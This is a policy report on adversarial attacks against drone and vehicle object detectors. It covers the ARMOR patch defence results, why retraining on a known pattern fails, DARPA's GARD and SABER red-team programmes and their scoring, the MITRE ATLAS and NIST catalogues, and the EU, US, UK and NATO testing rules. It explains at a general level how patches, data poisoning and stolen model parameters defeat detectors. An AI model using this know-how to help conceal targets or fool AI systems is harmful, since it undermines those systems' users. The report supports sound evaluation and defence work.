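ARMOR is the most relevant recent defence for drones because its designers tested it with printed patches on real cars. Wang, Lau and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and two institutions in Abu Dhabi, published it in August 2026. They used the side-street pictures and roof-patch design of Du and colleagues, and defended the same kind of detector, YOLOv3. They had only 780 labelled pictures for training, a realistic number for a unit that must label pictures of each new site by hand.

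The training has three stages. The first is ordinary fine-tuning on pictures of the site. In the second, the software blacks out everything except the cars and covers part of each car's roof with a patch of random noise, which changes every round. The detector therefore has to learn what a car looks like without the background or a full view of the roof. After the second stage, it also misidentified many other things as cars, so the third stage mixes in the original pictures.

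The table shows the detector's average confidence in cars that are really there. The usual threshold is 0.5.

| Test | Patch | Undefended | Fine-tuned only | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital | Computed on the undefended model | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital | Computed with knowledge of the defence | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Real cars | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
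| Real cars | Printed, computed on the undefended model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Toy cars with motion blur | None | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Toy cars with motion blur | Printed, computed on the undefended model | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The printed patch made the real cars almost invisible to the undefended detector, whose average confidence was 0.01, compared with 0.75 for ARMOR. In the digital tests, none of the other defences averaged above 0.48 against the patch computed on the undefended model. ARMOR also did well on drone footage of a car park, where its confidence was 0.71 against a patch computed with knowledge of the defence, compared with 0.43 for the fine-tuned detector.

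The attacker who made the printed patch knew nothing about the defence, so the 0.75 does not show how ARMOR would perform against an adaptive attack. Wang, Lau and colleagues ran adaptive attacks only digitally. The standard one lowered ARMOR's confidence to 0.62, and the strongest of five variations lowered it to 0.48, just under the usual threshold. Outsiders have often beaten defences that passed their inventors' own tests, so somebody else may well find a stronger attack. The physical trial also lacked a random-noise patch for comparison, which the digital tests included.

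Motion blur can also make a defended detector less confident about ordinary cars. The team tested this by filming palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors, because driving real cars fast in a narrow street would have been dangerous. They ran the footage through the detectors they had trained on the street pictures. ARMOR resisted the patch better than the others did, but its confidence in blurred cars without a patch was only 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the undefended detector. The team suspects that ARMOR relies more heavily on the appearance of the car itself, which blur changes. The training pictures showed only sharp cars, so training on blurred ones might fix this. Without that training, a force using such a defence could become worse at finding fast vehicles that carry no patch.

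### Why retraining on a known pattern does not stop the next one

An army that captures a patterned vehicle can photograph it and add the pictures to its training data. The model then learns to ignore that pattern, just as RAND's radar detector recovered after retraining on the reflector that had confused it. In the min-max formula, this replaces the maximum over all allowed perturbations with a single known one, $\delta_0$:

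$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)\big]$$

The loss becomes low at $\delta_0$ but not necessarily anywhere else, and the attacker can run the search again on the new model.

The 10,000-pixel linear model from the earlier worked example shows why blocking one patch leaves the attacker many others. A patch on 200 pixels lowered the model's score by 1.0. Suppose retraining sets the weights of those 200 pixels to zero, so that the old patch has no effect. The other 9,800 pixels keep their weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and a new patch on any 200 of them lowers the score by 1.0 again. After 50 such repairs, every weight would be zero and the model would recognise nothing.

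Real detectors are more complicated, but experiments on them gave similar results. In the ARMOR study, ordinary fine-tuning raised the detector's confidence against the old patch from 0.14 to 0.36, but confidence was back at 0.14 once the attacker computed a new patch for the fine-tuned model. Adding patches of random noise to the training raised that second figure only to 0.25, and most of ARMOR's further gain came from blacking out the background. Similarly, the patterned clothes of Zhang, Hu and colleagues rarely fooled an adversarially trained detector until the designers included that detector in the calculation.

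Adversarial training avoids the simplest form of this problem because it computes a new attack for every batch, so the model never trains on one fixed pattern for long. But the training covers only the kinds of perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$, so if it used square patches on roofs, a crew can try strips on the ground.

Retraining is still worth doing because it forces the enemy to make a new pattern. To compute one with full knowledge of the retrained model, the enemy needs a copy of it, so retraining protects in the same way as RAND's reserve models for as long as the new model stays secret. The enemy's crews must also print or paint the new pattern on every vehicle, which is slower than sending out a software update.

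## Testing fielded systems and the rules that require it

A force that buys a hardened detector still has to find out whether an enemy can make the drone carrying it fail. A robust accuracy score can't show this, because it measures only how one model performs under one kind of attack. A fielded system also has other sensors, a tracker and a supply of new training data, and the enemy will switch methods when one stops working.

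### From a model's score to a system's risk

Suppose a pattern on a vehicle fools a camera's detector in 90% of laboratory images, but the printed version works only half as often outdoors. If a second sensor independently finds 90% of the vehicles that the camera misses, the vehicle escapes 4.5% of the time. If the enemy also learns to blind the second sensor, the vehicle escapes 45% of the time, even though the laboratory result is unchanged.

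DARPA, the US defence research agency, makes a similar argument in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for bids for its current programme on attacks against military AI. In most studies, researchers had direct access to the model's input and parameters, and tested one image at a time. In military use, an attacker must first obtain the parameters. Movement, weather and the sensor's processing also alter the input. DARPA concludes that published results give an upper limit on how well attacks work, and that nobody knows whether real attacks would reach it.

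That limit covers only the kinds of attack that researchers have tried. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation by the programme's manager, marks eight points where an enemy could attack a battlefield system. For example, the enemy could put an adversarial patch in front of the camera, stage scenes so that the developer trains on misleading pictures, break into the training database, or tamper with the sensor or its data link. An enemy could also combine attacks. An intruder who steals the model's parameters can compute a patch on the real model instead of a surrogate, so a test that assumes a surrogate would understate the risk.

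Any test score also goes out of date when the developer retrains the model or the enemy finds a new attack. NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof in support of continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof, which extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, is a reason to keep testing, but it doesn't measure how often a particular drone will fail.

### GARD and its test tools

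DARPA announced its earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), in 2019. The programme aimed to develop defences against broad classes of attack, because defences built against one known attack kept failing against the next. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the research teams.

GARD's most visible products were tools for testing. Armory, a software testbed from Two Six Technologies, runs attacks against defences under repeatable conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began at IBM, supplies ready-made versions of published attacks and defences. With shared tools, a second laboratory can repeat the inventor's test of a defence and then try a stronger attack. Outsiders exposed many of the weak defences described earlier this way.

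MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, produced APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, taken at different distances and angles and in different light. The patches often lost their effect in these uncontrolled settings. Some still made detectors report the false object that the designers had chosen, occasionally even when the patch had been computed for a different model. MITRE's researchers also found that software could flag many of the patches as anomalies.

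APRICOT is better evidence than altered image files, but it tests detectors on photographs, with no vehicle, tracker or second sensor that could correct a mistake. GARD therefore left the military without a way to test a complete system. Bastian mentions the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in his presentation but still concludes that the Pentagon has no adequate tools for attacking AI systems under operational conditions. He adds that it has no suitable testing ground and no guidelines for certifying testers.

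### SABER's field exercises

In March 2025, DARPA invited bids for SABER, a programme to build a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, and have it attack real autonomous vehicles. The programme's premise, according to DARPA's *SABER*, is that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to battlefield systems is largely unknown.

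The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues says that attacks on AI have been demonstrated under real-world conditions and are growing more sophisticated. This and DARPA's statement can both be true, because the taxonomy's examples include altered stop signs and patterned glasses, which researchers tested outside any military operation. DARPA's statement is also limited to what the agency is free to publish.

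SABER has two exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle drives across rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed by misleading its perception software. In the second, a rotary-wing drone flies reconnaissance and strike missions after jamming has cut its link to its operator, and the red team tries to make the missions fail. The ground vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar and radar, while the drone will probably have only the two kinds of camera.

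In SABER's exercises, the red team starts without passwords, model parameters or hidden backdoors, and has to gain access as part of the attack. Stealing the parameters to compute a better patch counts, but taking over the steering directly doesn't, because SABER measures only failures caused through the AI. The exercises also include the software that retrains the models, so the red team can try to poison the training data, though the vehicle's developers may not train on the poisoned data.

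DARPA will compare four levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to a "hidden-box" level with less access than an ordinary black-box attack, according to its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The comparison could show how much a captured drone or a stolen model would help an enemy in the field, a figure missing from the published literature. RAND's study measured the value of such knowledge only with small image files. The red team will also have to deal with several sensors at once, and DARPA plans to test how much it matters whether an attack is easy to notice.

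The programme excludes language models, vision-language models and large generative models of any kind. DARPA expects battlefield systems in the next few years to rely on smaller models that classify what a sensor records. That expectation is reasonable for a drone with limited computing power, but the exclusion leaves out the attack in which written signs misdirected a drone in simulation.

The measures also capture some attacks better than others. An attack that makes the ground vehicle brake for a false obstacle counts as a success because it lowers the vehicle's speed, but one that makes it overlook a ditch might not slow it down until it crashed. Hiding a truck from the air, the subject of most of the vehicle research, would count as a success only in the second exercise, and only if it made a reconnaissance or strike mission fail.

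### How DARPA scores the red team

DARPA combines the damage, speed and cost of an attack in one number, the AI red team effectiveness:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower value means more damage. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1 and set how much each part matters.

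Suppose the ground vehicle averages 10 metres per second normally and 6 under attack, so $P$ is 0.6. If $T$ is 0.5, $C$ is 0.4 and the weights are equal, the average of the three is 0.5 and the score is 2.0. Each exercise consists of four week-long experiments over nine months. The first sets a baseline, and DARPA wants the score to be 10% higher in the second, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

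In the example, a 40% gain means a score of 2.8. The red team could achieve it without slowing the vehicle any further, by cutting $T$ and $C$ from a combined 0.9 to 0.47. Including cost makes sense, since a cheaper and faster attack is a greater threat because more enemy units could use it. But a commander who read only that the score had risen by 40% would not know whether the vehicle failed more often. Bastian describes the inverse of the score as a stand-in for operational security risk. The inverse falls as attacks improve, so a low number means high risk.

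DARPA may also change the weights between exercises and will set the time and cost scales separately for each one, so the ground vehicle's score will not be comparable with the drone's. For deciding whether to field either system, $P$ alone, reported for each level of access, would be more useful than the combined score.

### Contracts and results so far

At least three companies have SABER contracts. Lockheed Martin's is worth up to $4.7 million and runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028, according to HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a copy of the federal contract record. The call for bids drew 51 offers. BAE Systems' is worth up to $3.9 million and covers the same period (HigherGov's *HR001126CE030* (2026)). Kitware (2026), a software company leading the work on physical attacks, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Together the three contracts are worth up to about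 $12.6 million.

DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will tell the vehicles' developers what it finds, but the programme does not pay anyone to fix the weaknesses. Some announcements make it sound defensive, including Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) and Kitware's statement that it will develop techniques to protect against attacks.

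DARPA has not publicly named the vehicles. One bidder assumed in a question that the ground vehicle would come from RACER, another DARPA programme, and DARPA neither confirmed nor corrected this in its reply. RACER's software drives vehicles off-road without satellite positioning, and its final tests were complete by January 2026, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). The software would be a suitable target because the military could soon use it.

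If the programme began with the first contracts in February 2026 and has kept to its schedule, the first three ground experiments took place in June, August and November. The fourth would follow in February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from March to November that year. No results appear to be public as of early December 2026, and outsiders may never see them in full, because participants need a SECRET clearance and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

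Even good results would cover only two systems, a slow ground vehicle with many sensors and a fast drone with few. Bastian argues that methods developed on them should carry over to other battlefield systems. The procedures may carry over, but the success rates will be specific to the systems tested. DARPA's more lasting contribution could be a repeatable procedure that the Pentagon's regular testers can use on each new system. Those testers are involved in the programme. Bastian told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that its partners include the office of the Pentagon's director of operational testing.

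### Shared catalogues of attacks

A buyer who wants a system tested has to specify which attacks the tester should try. The NIST taxonomy gives each kind of attack a definition and a reference number. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Evasion and black-box evasion have separate numbers, so a contract can require tests of both.

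The taxonomy is voluntary, creates no legal standard and does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. It also describes the limits of defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, NIST says attacked inputs are often hard to detect because they can resemble the data the model was trained on. Formal proofs of a model's behaviour are so expensive that few organisations use them, and the field lacks reliable benchmarks for comparing defences.

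In a separate presentation, Vassilev says that no one can maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time, so organisations have to decide which matters more for each use. The leaderboard results described earlier fit this trade-off, since the robust models were less accurate on ordinary pictures. A base that uses a detector to prompt a guard to check a screen might reasonably choose differently from a force that uses one to guide a weapon.

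A draft of the next edition came out on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks against agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions using software tools, and adds a separate index for them. The change follows the commercial market, but the object detectors SABER is testing belong to the older class of predictive systems, for which the 2025 edition already has detailed categories.

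MITRE ATLAS, first published by MITRE and Microsoft in 2020, organises what attackers do into steps, such as gathering information about the model, gaining access and evading detection. It is modelled on MITRE's widely used catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. It counts control of the physical surroundings as one form of access. The step-by-step structure suits an exercise like SABER, where the red team has to plan the whole attack.

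ATLAS also collects case studies and separates exercises from real incidents. In one exercise, MITRE's red team used physical countermeasures to make a commercial face-identification service mistake one person for another. In one real incident, two people in China fed manipulated video into the face check of a government tax system and collected $77 million through false invoices. This attack didn't require them to compute a perturbation. The case studies help testers decide what to test, but like other public records of AI failures, they can't show how common such attacks are.

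### The EU's robustness rule

The most explicit legal duty is in Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their use. Where appropriate, their protections must cover adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It does not set a minimum robust accuracy or specify a standard attack, and leaves the details to technical standards.

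Article 2 exempts AI marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. If a police force later adopts a military detector for law enforcement, the exemption no longer applies. A product sold for both military and civilian use also has to comply.

The Act classes searching a crowd for wanted faces as high-risk, but its high-risk list excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as gates that match a traveller to a passport. The robustness duty therefore does not apply to these gates, even though impersonation is the main threat there. The list does not name number-plate readers.

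Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the requirements for most high-risk uses apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement that would give suppliers of police and border systems until December 2027 at the latest. Under the original text, high-risk systems already in use by public authorities have until August 2030, unless their makers change the design significantly before then. A police force could therefore run an untested face-search system for years after the testing requirement first applies to new ones.

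### American, British and NATO rules

The closest American equivalent is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, which requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. They must work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This description of the attacker is more demanding than the one in the EU's Act, and seems to cover, for example, a vehicle crew that repaints its truck after each software update.

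The directive does not mention adversarial examples by name or say how skilled the simulated enemy must be. It required realistic testing against such an enemy, but two years later, in a 2025 presentation, Bastian said that the Pentagon had no established process for testing AI security in this way. The directive covers weapons, so software such as Maven, which recommends targets to people, appears to fall outside it. The directive also requires new tests after a system changes, which could conflict with the wish to retrain a model at the front within days.

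In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on securing AI and a framework of security requirements for its suppliers. The act leaves the choice of tests to the department. A policy that concentrated on passwords, data storage and stolen models would do little to counter adversarial examples, such as a roof painted to mislead an image-recognition system.

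The UK relies on internal rules and voluntary guidance. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, published in November 2024, directs the ministry's teams to make AI dependable throughout its life. A separate government code on AI cyber security, from January 2025, calls for developers to test systems before release and recommends independent testers. NATO's members have agreed that AI should be tested for safety, security and robustness, and the alliance's revised strategy of July 2024 calls for a shared network of test facilities. The NATO commitments are political, and each member decides how to carry them out.

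| Rule or programme | Who tests | Attacker to test against | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Mostly the supplier, with outside assessment for some biometric systems | Adversarial examples, strength unspecified | No general duty to publish test results |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon developers and test organisations | An adaptive enemy, skill unspecified | No duty to publish |
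| UK code on AI cyber security | Developer, preferably with independent testers | Chosen by the developer | Voluntary |
| NATO principles | Each member | Chosen by the member | Chosen by the member |
| SABER | DARPA's red team | Four levels of access, several sensors | Only with DARPA's approval |

None of these rules sets a minimum strength for the attacks used in testing. A supplier could test a detector against a weak or outdated attack, report that it is robust, and arguably comply. The tests on GPT-5.4 described earlier show how misleading such a result can be. A rule could partly fix this by requiring an adaptive attack from a team that did not build the system, and a new test after each major update.

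Secrecy about results has a better justification, because an enemy could use a list of the patterns that defeat a drone to disguise its trucks. But an agency could disclose that an independent team had attacked a system, how much access the team had and when the test took place, without revealing the pattern or the success rate. The case for also publishing error rates is stronger for police cameras, because people who could be jailed over a false match have no other way to learn how easily the system can be fooled.
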